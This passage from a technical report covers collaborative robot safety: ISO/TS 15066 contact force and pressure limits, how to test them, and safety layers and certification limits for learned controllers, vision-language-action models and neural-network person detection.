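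A factor of two is therefore a fair average for force and cautious for pressure, but it can be far off at a given point, since the ratios ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 for force and from 1.4 to 5.6 for pressure. Volunteers tolerated somewhat more in an impact on the head, where ISO allows no increase. Allowing none there is still sensible, because pain doesn't reliably show how badly a blow has injured the brain or an eye.

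#### The robot's effective mass

A robot's effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow, but the approximation M/2 + mL gives one value for the whole robot. A bent arm pushed sideways swings away easily and feels light, while a straight arm pushed along its length can't fold and feels far heavier.

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) argues that ISO's approximation of a robot's effective mass is too high in most cases, which makes the robot slower than necessary. For a Franka Emika arm, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues give 5.5 kg by ISO's method and 2.9 kg from the arm's actual dynamics. But Zanella and colleagues warn that in some postures the true effective mass is higher than the approximation, which makes the calculated speed unsafe.

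How much this matters depends on what the arm hits:

| True effective mass of the example arm | Highest speed, free hand | Highest speed, chest | Highest first-contact speed, hand against the bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 1.37 m/s | 0.69 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| 15 kg | 1.35 m/s | 0.54 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| 30 kg | 1.33 m/s | 0.43 m/s | 0.19 m/s |

The robot's mass greatly affects the result when a hand is trapped, but hardly affects it when the hand is free, because the hand is so much lighter than the robot. Integrators should therefore use a less conservative value for the robot's mass only where people can recoil.

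Even with a better estimate of the mass, though, the formula can underestimate the force on a trapped hand. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues ran four commercial arms into a measuring device at speeds that should have produced no more than 280 newtons on a hand that couldn't recoil. The measured peaks ranged from 228 to 427 newtons. The Techman arm produced the highest peak, even though the team had used its total weight in the calculation, including parts that don't move, which should have made the estimate too high. When they used the more exact mass for the Franka arm, which allowed a higher speed, the force reached 413 newtons.

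The same team concluded that the formula usually overestimates forces on the back, but their numbers don't clearly support this. For the Franka arm, with a limit of 420 newtons, the formula gives a speed of 1.02 m/s, but the paper lists 0.63 m/s. At 0.63 m/s the formula predicts 260 newtons, and the device measured 300 in one position and 237 in another, which is reasonable agreement. The finding about hands matters more, since people usually put their hands near a robot rather than their backs.

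### Measuring the finished application

Because the formula is unreliable for clamping, the integrator has to measure the forces and pressures on the finished application. ISO/PAS 5672, published in 2023, describes how to do this. Like ISO/TS 15066, it is a specification rather than a full standard. Annex N of the 2025 edition of Part 2 also covers these measurements, and DGUV's guide gives many of the practical details.

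#### Choosing the contact points

The risk assessment has already listed the possible contacts, and the integrator now picks the worst of them for testing. DGUV suggests thinking about people who reach in by reflex, lean over to watch, try to clear a fault or catch a falling part. For the example bench, the list might be:

- the worker's hand between the part and the benchtop;
- fingers between the gripper and the edge of the measuring fixture;
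- the arm's elbow against the worker's upper arm;
- the part against the chest of someone leaning forward.

The force of a contact also depends on its position. In tests by Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, moving the contact point 10 to 20 cm closer to the robot's base raised the force on a simulated hand by 61 to 135 newtons. Testing only at the delivery point could miss higher forces closer to the base.

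#### Taking the measurement

The measuring device imitates the body with a spring as stiff as the body region and a rubber or foam pad for the soft tissue. A force sensor records the load, and a pressure-sensitive film shows how it spreads over the surface. The spring for a hand has a stiffness of 75 N/mm. DGUV says this spring can be used for the whole body if the head and neck are out of reach, because it is then the stiffest of the springs needed and gives the highest force.

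The tester fixes the measuring device to the bench, runs the program with the real gripper and part, and lets the arm hit the device. The sensor has to record at least 1,000 readings a second because the peak is short. Only safety functions may limit the force or speed during the test. If an ordinary setting in the program also slows the arm, the tester must switch it off or assume the worst case, because a programmer could change that setting later.

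DGUV wants the device fixed for free impacts as well, so that results are repeatable. But a fixed device can't move away as a free hand can. At 1.0 m/s, the two-mass model gives 208 newtons for a free hand and 1,061 newtons for a fixed device with the same spring. An integrator who used the raw reading would have to slow the arm to 0.26 m/s for a contact that the formula allows at 1.35 m/s. An earlier design of the device included software corrections for the movement and inertia of the body part. The result means little unless the test report states whether the tester applied such corrections.

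#### Comparing the result with the limits

Suppose the test for a hand on the example bench at 0.25 m/s gives these results:

| | Measured | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force | 240 N | 280 N |
| Lasting force | 90 N | 140 N |
| Peak pressure | 430 N/cm² | 380 N/cm² |
| Lasting pressure | 160 N/cm² | 190 N/cm² |

The contact fails because one of the four values is too high. DGUV advises lowering the robot's force and speed settings first. If pressure rises in proportion to speed, the arm would have to slow to 0.22 m/s. If the pressure is still too high, the design has to change, for example by giving the gripper a wider or softer surface. When handing over the machine, the integrator must also give the customer the force and pressure values for each expected contact.

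Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to set up the test for one contact point and one body part and find a speed that met the limit. At that rate, testing three points for two body parts takes 5.2 hours, without any pressure measurements. The factory should repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes the program, the gripper or the part, and DGUV recommends a yearly inspection because worn joints and brakes can change the forces. This work is a small burden for a cell that makes the same part for years, but it could cancel out much of the benefit of working without a fence for a workshop that changes parts every week.

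### How far measuring devices disagree

Two testers can get different results from the same robot. Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont (2022), in *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices*, compared three commercial devices at the German accident insurers' research institute. They struck each one with a pendulum at energies of about 0.5 and 1 joule. (In theory, 0.5 joules on the spring for a hand gives 274 newtons, so the lower energy is close to the limit that matters most.)

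The peak forces measured by the devices differed by 5% on average and by up to 10% with the same settings. Repeated impacts on a single device varied by 0.4 to 1.4%, so most of the difference came from how the manufacturers had built the devices. For the softest pad, one manufacturer used foam and the others used rubber. One device also had a heavier moving part, about 1.5 kg, which made its readings overshoot the true value by 10 to 25% in fast tests.

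At a limit of 280 newtons, a 10% difference between devices is 28 newtons. A robot that passes with 265 newtons on one device could fail with 290 on another. The example contact, at 240 newtons, would pass on either. An integrator whose result is within 10% of the limit should slow the robot slightly rather than look for a device that gives a lower reading.

The study covered only three devices and didn't test the pressure films, which are probably less accurate. The film in the Fraunhofer experiments alone had an error of up to 10%, compared with about 2% for the force sensors. The larger error matters because pressure often determines whether a contact passes.

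### Whether simulation can replace tests

In 2017, DGUV hoped that robot manufacturers would one day supply simulation tools that made measurements unnecessary, but none existed yet. The two-mass formula is a very simple simulation, and its errors for trapped hands show what a better one must include. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues list the robot's sensitivity to contact, its force thresholds and its braking distance, all of which change with its posture. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) says that predicting the load requires a model of the robot, the contact and the controller together. Manufacturers know how their controllers react, but integrators usually don't. The Kirschner team couldn't even find, in the manufacturers' information, reliable masses for the moving parts of three of its four robot arms.

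As a compromise, the team proposes maps of forces already measured for a given robot. The integrator looks up the position and the body part, finds a speed that is likely to meet the limit, and starts testing at that speed. This could cut the number of trials for each contact from the six or so that the team needed to one or two. The maps wouldn't cover a new gripper or a part with a different edge, because they show force but not pressure.

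Before the cell is built, simulation can show which of a hundred points along the arm's path is likely to be the worst, and whether a planned speed is clearly too high. For the example bench, the formula is enough to reject 1.0 m/s wherever the arm could hit the worker's chest, but not to approve 0.25 m/s for a trapped hand. The calculated force on the hand is 265 newtons, only 5% below the limit, and one of the four tested arms exceeded its prediction by more than 50%.

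## Using learned motion with conventional safety functions

The contact tests in the example cell make sense because the arm repeats the same path with every part. A learned controller generates motions as it runs, using camera images and other sensor readings, so its next movement may be one that nobody has tested. Engineers therefore usually rely on separate, conventionally engineered functions for safety. The learned controller generates the motions, while the safety functions enforce limits on the arm's speed, space, force and separation from people, and stop the arm if it violates one.

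### One control cycle

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe one such arrangement in detail. Their controller learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for reaching a goal. Every 200 milliseconds it chooses a new target position for the joints. A separate program checks the motion every 4 milliseconds:

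1. The program plans the arm's next short step towards the target, followed by a braking movement that would bring the arm to rest.
2. From the person's measured position, it calculates all the space their body could reach before the arm stopped, assuming that no part of the body moves faster than 2.0 m/s.
3. It checks whether the arm could meet the person at any moment until the arm is at rest.
4. If not, the arm takes the step.
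5. If so, the arm carries out the last braking movement that passed the check.

The arm starts at rest and takes a step only if a safe stop can follow it, so a safe stop is always available. The check has to run much faster than the learned controller because a person can move 0.40 m in 200 milliseconds. If the example arm were moving straight toward someone at 1.0 m/s, the check would fail once the gap fell below 2.0 × 0.4 + 0.25 = 1.05 m, plus an allowance for measurement errors.

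A nonsensical target from the learned controller can only fail the check, so the reliability of the stop depends on the parts that carry it out. Suppose the scanner in the example cell fails dangerously 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the safety controller 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ times and the contactors that cut the power 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ times. The total is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, within the limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ for the robot's safety functions. The learned controller isn't part of this sum, so replacing it with a new version doesn't change the total.

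Learned motion can be combined with conventional safety functions only if the learned controller can't change their settings. Part 2 of the ISO standard has separate clauses on setting those parameters, the payload and the tool's reference point. If the controller could enter a new payload or trigger the reset, its mistakes would affect the safety stop.

The argument also depends on a stopped robot being safe. A robot that falls over without power isn't safe when stopped, nor is an arm that has already trapped a hand. Thumm and Althoff's checking program was research software timed on a laptop. It shows how to separate the two jobs, but a factory would still have to build the check to PL d or whatever level its risk assessment requires.

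### Picking parts from a bin

The robot application, as ISO defines it, includes the task program and the workpieces. With a learned controller, the trained model does much of the task program's work, so the integrator has to assess every motion that the limits allow. (Whether a retrained model also needs a new legal assessment is a separate question.)

Suppose the machined parts in the example cell now arrive loose in a bin. A learned controller chooses which part to pick and where to grip it, then carries it to the worker at the bench. The safety functions still work, but some of the assumptions behind their settings may no longer hold:

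| Safety measure | What still holds | What the fixed program used to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of 0.25 m/s at the bench | The tool holder stays below the limit | The far end of the part moves slowly too |
| Limit on the arm's space | The arm stays inside its boundary | The part doesn't stick out past the boundary |
| Separation distance | The arm stops in time with the expected load | The gripper holds exactly one 5 kg part |
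| Limits on contact force and pressure | The arm keeps to its speed and force settings | The padded gripper faces the worker |
| Gripper that stays closed without power | The fingers keep their grip | The grip is firm enough for the hardest stop |

A 0.4 m part sticks out 0.2 m on each side if the gripper holds it in the middle, but nearly 0.4 m if the gripper holds one end, so the boundary of the protected space may need another 0.2 m. The wrist can also swing the part quickly while the tool holder barely moves. At 90 degrees per second, the far end moves at 0.63 m/s, two and a half times the limit at the bench. The integrator could limit the wrist to 36 degrees per second or monitor the speed of a point 0.4 m from the gripper.

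If the arm picks up two parts hooked together, the load is 10 kg and the stopping distance at full speed grows from 250 to 280 mm. At 0.25 m/s, the calculated force on a trapped hand rises from 265 to 306 newtons, above the limit of 280 newtons. A sensor in the wrist could weigh each load before the arm leaves the bin, but if the separation distance depends on that measurement, weighing becomes a safety function too. It may be simpler to always assume 10 kg and accept a slightly lower speed.

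The learned controller may also grip a part too loosely to hold it through a hard stop. If the part came loose one metre above the floor while still moving at its full speed of 1.0 m/s, it would land about 0.45 m further on. That is farther than the arm travels while stopping, and a separation distance calculated for the arm alone doesn't allow for it.

The integrator also cannot be sure which side of the part will face the worker. A burr that used to face away may now face the worker, so removing burrs in the mill becomes essential.

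The fixed program had a few places where the arm could trap a hand, and the integrator measured them. An arm that reaches anywhere in a bin might have 40, counting those at the bin's walls and the frame of the mill. The Kirschner team needed 0.87 hours for each contact point and body part, so testing all 40 for hands alone would take about 35 hours. ISO 13854, which Part 2 cites, gives minimum gaps that avoid crushing, including 100 mm for a hand. Limiting the arm's space can keep such a gap around the mill, but the gripper has to go close to the bin's walls to pick anything up.

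#### Analysing commands instead of paths

Nobody can list the paths of a learned controller in advance, so it helps to start the hazard analysis from its commands, as STPA does. With the command "open the gripper", for example, opening too early could drop the part on someone's foot. If the gripper never opens, the worker may tug at the part and get a finger caught. The integrator can prevent early opening by letting the gripper open only when a sensor on the bench detects the part resting there, whatever the learned controller commands.

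For each hazard, the team should then ask whether protection relies on a safety function, a physical feature of the cell or a behavior the controller has learned. Retraining may change a learned behavior, such as always gripping the part in the middle, even if it held for every pick during commissioning, but it doesn't change a boundary that the arm can't pass.

In this cell, it is probably best to keep the learned motion away from the worker. The learned controller picks parts from the bin behind a fence and places each one in a shaped holder that it fits in only one orientation. A scale under the holder confirms that the holder contains only one part. A conventional program then grips the part at a known place and carries it to the bench, where the earlier measurements apply again. If the extra handling takes four seconds, it uses less than 2% of the four minutes between deliveries.

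### Experiments with safety layers near people

#### Collisions and success

Thumm and Althoff tested their system in simulation, with an arm on a table and a recording of a person who walks up and uses a wrench. In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random positions. Without the safety layer, it hit the person while moving in about 20% of episodes. With the layer, it never did. By the end of training, both versions reached the goal in about 65% of episodes. With the layer, the recorded person walked into the motionless arm in another 10%, and the remaining 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

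In the second experiment, the person stood on the shortest path to the goal. The unprotected controller hit the person in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes after that, and it never learned to reach the goal. The protected controller learned to go around the person. The safety layer also gave it more opportunity to learn by preventing collisions, which end the episode.

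The success rates come from only one recording, so they are a poor guide to other work. The collision results depend less on the recording, because the check allows for any movement up to 2.0 m/s. The guarantee does not cover someone who runs or whom the sensors miss.

#### The cost in stops

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measured how often such a layer has to intervene. When an arm reached for targets near a simulated person, the layer intervened in 2.5% of the learned controller's steps, and in up to 7.5% early in training. If each step lasts 200 milliseconds, 2.5% means one intervention every eight seconds on average. An intervention may not stop the arm completely, but a worker would notice it braking that often.

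The researchers cut the intervention rate to about 0.25%, or one every 80 seconds, by checking each proposed action in full before the arm began it and replacing any that would lead to an intervention. Using random safe actions as replacements didn't reduce performance. Penalising the controller for interventions worked less well. In a simpler test with a moving point robot, a small penalty had no effect, and a slightly larger one made the controller avoid interventions even at the expense of its task.

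Fewer interventions also make a fault in the safety layer less dangerous. If a conventional program never exceeds the speed limit, a broken speed monitor may do no harm for months. A learned controller that runs into the limit every few minutes would exceed it soon after the monitor failed, possibly with someone in the way. An integrator using such a controller can't easily claim that the dangerous event is improbable, which ISO 13849-1 accepts as grounds for going down one performance level.

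#### Allowing gentle contact

A safety layer that prevents every contact often stops the arm when people work close by. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents SARA shield, a safety layer that allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough. In each cycle, it checks whether the arm could trap the person against something. This is possible only if the person can reach both the arm and a fixed surface, the gap between them is small enough to hold the body part, and the arm is moving towards the surface. If trapping is possible, SARA shield applies a stricter energy limit.

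Six people each did five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in the workspace of a motionless robot. The researchers then simulated how much of its planned path the robot would have completed under different safety rules:

| Safety rule | Share of the unrestricted path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
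| Stop at the last possible moment before contact | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield, telling the two kinds of contact apart | 92.6% |

The first rule does badly because the participants were working close to the robot nearly all the time. The differences would be much smaller for a bench where someone reaches in every four minutes. In a trial with a real moving arm, the shield achieved 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for the rule that stops the arm at the last moment.

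The team also tested four tool shapes against five simulated body parts by driving the arm into a measuring device. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. However, the team entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so these tests checked the speed control but not the tracking of people. The limits for sharp tools are provisional, since ISO sets none and the team assumed that human skin resembles animal dew claws.

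Using SARA shield in the example cell would require a map of every surface that could trap someone, including the bin. It would also require the correct payload value, because it calculates energy from the arm's mass. It assumes that people don't move into the arm in a way that hurts them. The robot in these tests followed a simple pick-and-place path, so the tests support the safety layer but don't show how a learned controller would perform under it.

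#### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula that is positive while the robot is in a safe state and reaches zero at the boundary of the safe states. At each step, the controller searches for the command closest to the intended one that won't push the value below zero. Parma and colleagues built their separation controller this way and saw the gain in production and the brief violations described earlier.

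The controller has to solve an optimisation problem every 2 milliseconds. In 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour, it failed to finish in time and repeated the previous command instead. One repeat hardly matters, since an arm at 1.0 m/s moves only 2 mm before the next attempt. Several consecutive repeats could matter, so a designer who wants to use the method as a safety function would need an independent timer that stops the arm when they occur.

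### Whether workers can anticipate the motion

Workers beside a conventional robot soon learn its path. Parma and colleagues warn that a robot which leaves its planned path to avoid people may confuse the operator. One of their two methods let the robot move far into the operator's workspace. The other kept it closer to the planned path, reducing the average deviation in simulation from 38 to 14 mm. But they measured only the robot's path, not whether people could predict it. In the real trial of SARA shield, the robot worked about as efficiently when people could see it moving as it did with the recordings, but this is little evidence of what they expected it to do.

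There is therefore little direct evidence on learned motion, but the older reaction-time experiments suggest a reason for caution. The men in the pilot study by Helander, Karwan and Etherton knew what normal movement looked like because the arm only moved back and forth between two points. If every pick follows a different path, an unusual movement may be a fault or just the next pick, and a worker who waits to find out has less time to react.

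This affects the required performance level at the bench, where PL d was enough only because the worker had a fair chance of pulling a hand away. If the arm can approach from any side, the integrator may have to assume that the worker can hardly ever avoid harm, which gives PL e on the risk graph. A fixed delivery path from the shaped holder would justify keeping PL d.

### Vision-language-action models

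A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the cabinet" into robot movements, many times a second. It can attempt tasks that nobody programmed individually, but tests usually measure only whether it finishes them.

#### Success that hides unsafe motion

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to two existing sets of simulated tasks without changing the tasks. The checks cover eight kinds of problem, including excessive contact force, knocking other objects aside, tilting a held object and letting it slip. Fifteen models succeeded in more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, yet each broke at least one safety rule in 18 to 28% of runs. In kitchen tasks, each model broke a rule in 38 to 56% of its successful runs.

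More capable models weren't always safer. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA-7B, but it completed 72.0% of runs without a violation, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B.

The scenes contain no people, so these figures aren't injury rates. Some violations, such as moving a nearby object by more than 5 mm, would hurt nobody. But the 200-newton force limit is higher than ISO's limits of 140 newtons for a clamped hand and 65 for a face, so a run that passes could still injure someone. For the example cell, the slipping and tilting are more informative than the totals because a speed limit or a scanner wouldn't catch them.

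#### Adding a filter

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts a control barrier function between a model called π0.5 and a simulated arm. The filter, AEGIS, uses the image and the instruction to identify the obstacle most likely to be in the way, then encloses that obstacle and the gripper in separate ellipsoids. It then changes the model's command only as much as necessary to keep the ellipsoids apart. The team tested it on 1,600 episodes with obstacles placed near the target or directly in the path.

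| | π0.5 alone | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Tasks completed | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Long tasks completed | 54.3% | 46.3% |

Avoiding obstacles usually also improved task performance, because the arm no longer knocked over things in front of its target. On long tasks, however, it made performance worse. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the model may behave erratically.

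The arm still hit something in 31% of episodes. The paper's proof that the filter prevents collisions covers only the gripper, not the rest of the arm, and assumes that the filter has found the right obstacle and enclosed all of it. A vision-language model chooses that obstacle, so this outer layer depends on a learned part. Thumm and Althoff's layer had reliable measurements of the person's position, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

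*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) ties the filter even more closely to the model. The filter distinguishes the target from the obstacles using the model's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image influence its output. This is convenient, but if the model's interpretation of the scene is wrong, the filter is likely to be wrong in the same way, so a safety function should have a separate source of information.

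Filters have also helped robots that follow directions through buildings. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested six navigation models under the usual rules, which let a robot slide along whatever it hits, and found that 38.5 to 56.8% of their successful runs included a collision. Under stricter rules that block the sliding, a simple filter that vetoed risky forward moves and steered the robot clear removed 62 to 98% of the collision steps. It also raised the rate at which the models reached their goals by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points.

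### Hazards that depend on meaning

Suppose the worker at the example bench asks for the next part, and the arm brings one that is still hot enough to burn from a heavy cut. The arm keeps to its speed limit, stops at the right distance and touches the worker's hand gently, so every safety function has worked, but the part still burns the worker. The same problem arises if the arm brings a container of solvent or is told to fetch from the wrong machine.

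Researchers disagree about what this implies. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, says the main question in manufacturing is whether safety-certified control layers can constrain what these models do. It calls the conflict between flexible models and predictable, certifiable behaviour a core barrier to industrial use. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) focuses on the model itself, testing both physical safety and the understanding of instructions, and supplies 19,664 collision-free demonstrations for training. Training on varied examples produced safer movements, but misunderstood instructions still limited the models' success rate.

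The learned part needs assurance because only it handles the meaning of the instruction, but it is hard to show that it is reliable enough. Fan and colleagues retrained π0.5 with their safety results and raised its share of safe runs on one set of tasks from 85.0 to 90.8%. If the other 9.2% of runs were unsafe at the example cell's 15 deliveries an hour, there would be more than one violation an hour, though few would be dangerous. PL d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, a factory would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for one robot. A fleet of 1,000 robots could do it in about four months of continuous running, provided nobody changed the model or the work during that time.

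Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, try to add semantic checks to the outer layer. A language model translates written safety rules into executable checks, which two processors run in parallel to aim for Category 3 and PL d. The second processor protects against a hardware fault but not against a mistranslated rule, because both processors would apply it. An engineer should therefore review and test each translated rule before the robot uses it, as with any other safety software.

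In a factory cell, the integrator can often replace a question of meaning with a simple measurement. A temperature sensor under the shaped holder can block the delivery of a hot part. A locked cupboard keeps solvent out of the arm's reach, and an interlock on the mill's door prevents the arm from fetching a part while the cutter turns, whatever the worker asks for. The integrator can also restrict instructions to a short list. If the parts and requests are known, these measures and the ordinary safety functions can cover the hazards without the integrator having to show how well the model understands the task.

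Conventional safety functions are not enough for a robot that accepts any object and any instruction, because nobody can fit a sensor for every way an object might be harmful. Such a robot needs evidence that its learned component is safe, and violation rates of 18 to 28% in simulation are far too high to provide it. Until that evidence exists, the integrator has to limit what the robot can pick up and what people can ask it to do.

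## Using machine learning to detect people in a safety function

A learned controller that picks parts can make mistakes without hurting anyone, as long as a conventional scanner or light curtain still stops the arm. This protection disappears if detecting people also depends on a trained model. Suppose the integrator of the example cell replaces the gate with a camera mounted above the floor. A neural network, trained on labelled pictures of people, checks each image and triggers a protective stop when it detects someone. If it misses the technician who comes in to clear a jam, the arm keeps moving.

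### Failures with nothing broken

The calculation behind a performance level counts random hardware faults. Suppose the camera fails dangerously 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, its computer 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ times and the contactors 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ times. The total is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the robot standard's limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, so by this calculation the stop reaches PL d.

Suppose the network misses one entry in 1,000. The technician goes in six times in an eight-hour shift, or 0.75 times an hour, so the network misses someone 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. That is about 2,000 times the hardware figure and too high even for PL a. The hardware calculation leaves these misses out because no component has failed.

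Ordinary software can also fail when no part has broken. Safety standards control such errors through the development process rather than trying to count them. Engineers write a specification, trace each requirement to the code, and review and test the result. A trained network fits this process badly, for reasons set out in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The training pictures take the place of a specification, so engineers have no requirement such as "detect a technician kneeling behind the mill" to trace. Adding pictures of kneeling people may also change how well the network detects standing people, so engineers can't check each improvement separately.

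Conventional sensors have weaknesses too. For example, very dark clothing reflects little of a laser scanner's light, but the manufacturer knows this from the physics and can test the scanner with a dark cylinder of a set size. Nobody knows the worst case for a neural network in the same way, and TR 5469 warns that small, seemingly random changes to an image can make a deep network misclassify it.

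Standards for road vehicles treat this kind of failure separately. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers hardware and systematic faults, while ISO 21448 covers "functional insufficiencies" in systems with complex sensors such as cameras. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements both with requirements for AI. Factory machinery has no equally complete set of standards. When TR 5469 came out in 2024, mature functional safety standards did not address AI, and some explicitly prohibited it.

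### How much testing would be enough

Testing might provide the evidence if process can't. Suppose the stop fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour, and a factory runs it for N hours without a failure.

1. The chance of seeing no failure in N hours is e^(−λN).
2. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%.
3. Setting e^(−λN) = 0.05 gives λ = ln 20 / N, or about 3/N.

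This is where the three million hours given earlier for PL d came from, as the upper end of PL d is 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. The table also gives the running time for other targets. The last column assumes 1,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year.

| Target | Highest failure rate per hour | Hours without a failure | One robot, running continuously | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 3 days |
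| PL b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 27 days |
| PL c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 114 years | 3 months |
| PL d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 9 months |
| Robot standard's limit | 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 million | 773 years | 20 months |
| PL e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 7.5 years |

One failure during the test raises the test time required for PL d from 3 million to 4.7 million hours, and two failures raise it to 6.3 million.

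Hours are a convenient but slightly misleading unit, because the network can miss a person only when someone is there. At 0.75 entries an hour, 3 million hours contain 2.25 million entries, and the network has to detect every one. At the bench, where the worker reaches in 15 times an hour, the same 3 million hours contain 45 million reaches. Frequent visits provide evidence faster, but they also require a lower miss rate per visit, so the time needed stays the same. A test team that staged entries all day could finish much sooner, provided the staged entries resembled real ones.

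#### Why more images don't help much

Successive images from a camera aren't independent tests of whether a system detects people. If grey overalls blend into a grey milling machine in one image, they will probably do so in the next. A camera that takes 20 images a second produces millions in a few days, but these provide far fewer independent tests.

Suppose the network misses a visible person in 10% of images. If the errors were independent, the chance of ten misses in a row would be one in ten billion. But suppose in one entry in 1,000 the person's clothing or posture makes the network miss them in every image. The network then misses one entry in 1,000 however many images it checks. The average miss rate per image would rise only from 10% to 10.09%, so a test that counted only images would hardly reveal the problem.

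A sequence of n images with correlation ρ between them is equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent images. A ten-second visit with 200 images and a correlation of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to about 2 independent images. Waiting for more images also takes time. If the integrator counts on detection within ten images, half a second can pass, and in that time the person and the arm can together close 1.3 m at full speed.

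### Fleets, simulation and a second channel

A fleet collects operating hours quickly, but those hours are useful as evidence only if someone knows when the network has missed a person. Most misses would go unreported because the arm would be elsewhere and nobody would be hurt. The fleet therefore needs an independent record of when people enter, such as the signal from a floor scanner. The scanner should also continue to control the stop during the trial, so that the technicians' safety doesn't depend on the network being tested.

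A fleet average can hide a high miss rate at one site. Suppose 999 cells have no misses, but the remaining cell is in a factory that buys new overalls, and the network misses people wearing them once in 100 entries. The fleet then averages one miss in 100,000 entries, but the technician in that factory goes undetected about once every 133 hours. Retraining the network on the new overalls creates a different model, so the earlier hours no longer count in full. A supplier that updates its model every six months would never complete the nine months needed for PL d.

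Simulation can produce a million entries without endangering anyone. According to TR 5469, it also gives the tester the correct answer for every image and makes it easy to inject faults. But the bound of 3/N then applies only to simulated people. If the simulator renders wrinkled fabric too smoothly, more runs will not correct the estimate. TR 5469 therefore calls for checks on the simulation tools, including a comparison with physical tests. Simulation is most useful for finding weak spots, such as a corner of the cell where the network often misses a crouching figure. The team can then test these with real people and the arm switched off.

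A second detector can bring the rate of missed entries within PL d, but only if the two detectors rarely miss the same person. If two networks each miss one entry in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in a million entries, or 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is within PL d. But if they share only 5% of their misses, both miss about one entry in 20,000, or 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is PL a. To stay within PL d, they could share no more than about one miss in 750.

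It takes only 3,000 entries to show that each network misses fewer than one in 1,000. Showing that they rarely fail together takes as many joint trials as testing a single detector to PL d, unless there is a physical reason to expect their failures to be independent. There is little reason to expect this of two networks trained on the same pictures. TR 5469 recommends diversity in the teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. The case for independence is stronger for a camera and a laser scanner than for two cameras, because poor contrast doesn't affect the scanner's distance measurement. A stack of castings could still hide a person from both.

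### What the technical guidance asks

#### Uses and classes of AI

TR 5469 sorts AI by how it is used and by how well existing methods can assure it. The examples in this table apply its usage levels to the example cell.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A camera network triggers the protective stop |
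| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A model reports that the scanner's window may be dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that decides automatically | A model helps to write the stop logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decision | A model suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A camera slows the arm before anyone reaches the scanner's zone |
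| D | Separated so that it can't affect the safety function | A model inspects finished parts on its own computer |

Only level D allows a model to keep learning after the system goes into service.

In technology Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing safety standards. In Class II, those standards are only partly sufficient, but additional methods can cover the rest. In Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. Components of one product can fall into different classes. The software libraries that run a network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

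The distinction between Class II and Class III largely decides whether a camera network can trigger the stop. For Class II, TR 5469 calls for an appropriate set of additional requirements. For Class III, it identifies none that would reduce the risk sufficiently at any level from A1 to C. TR 5469 doesn't give a numerical test for telling the two classes apart, so two assessors could examine the same person detector and reach opposite conclusions.

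For Class II, the team derives acceptance criteria for collecting the data, training the model and producing its output. The data have to correspond to the hazard analysis. If the analysis lists a technician kneeling at the mill, the team checks that the data include enough different examples of this case and cover its reasonable variations. It also checks that small changes in the picture don't change the result. Training and test data have to be independent, so the team shouldn't train on one half of a video and test on the other.

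#### Recommended architectures

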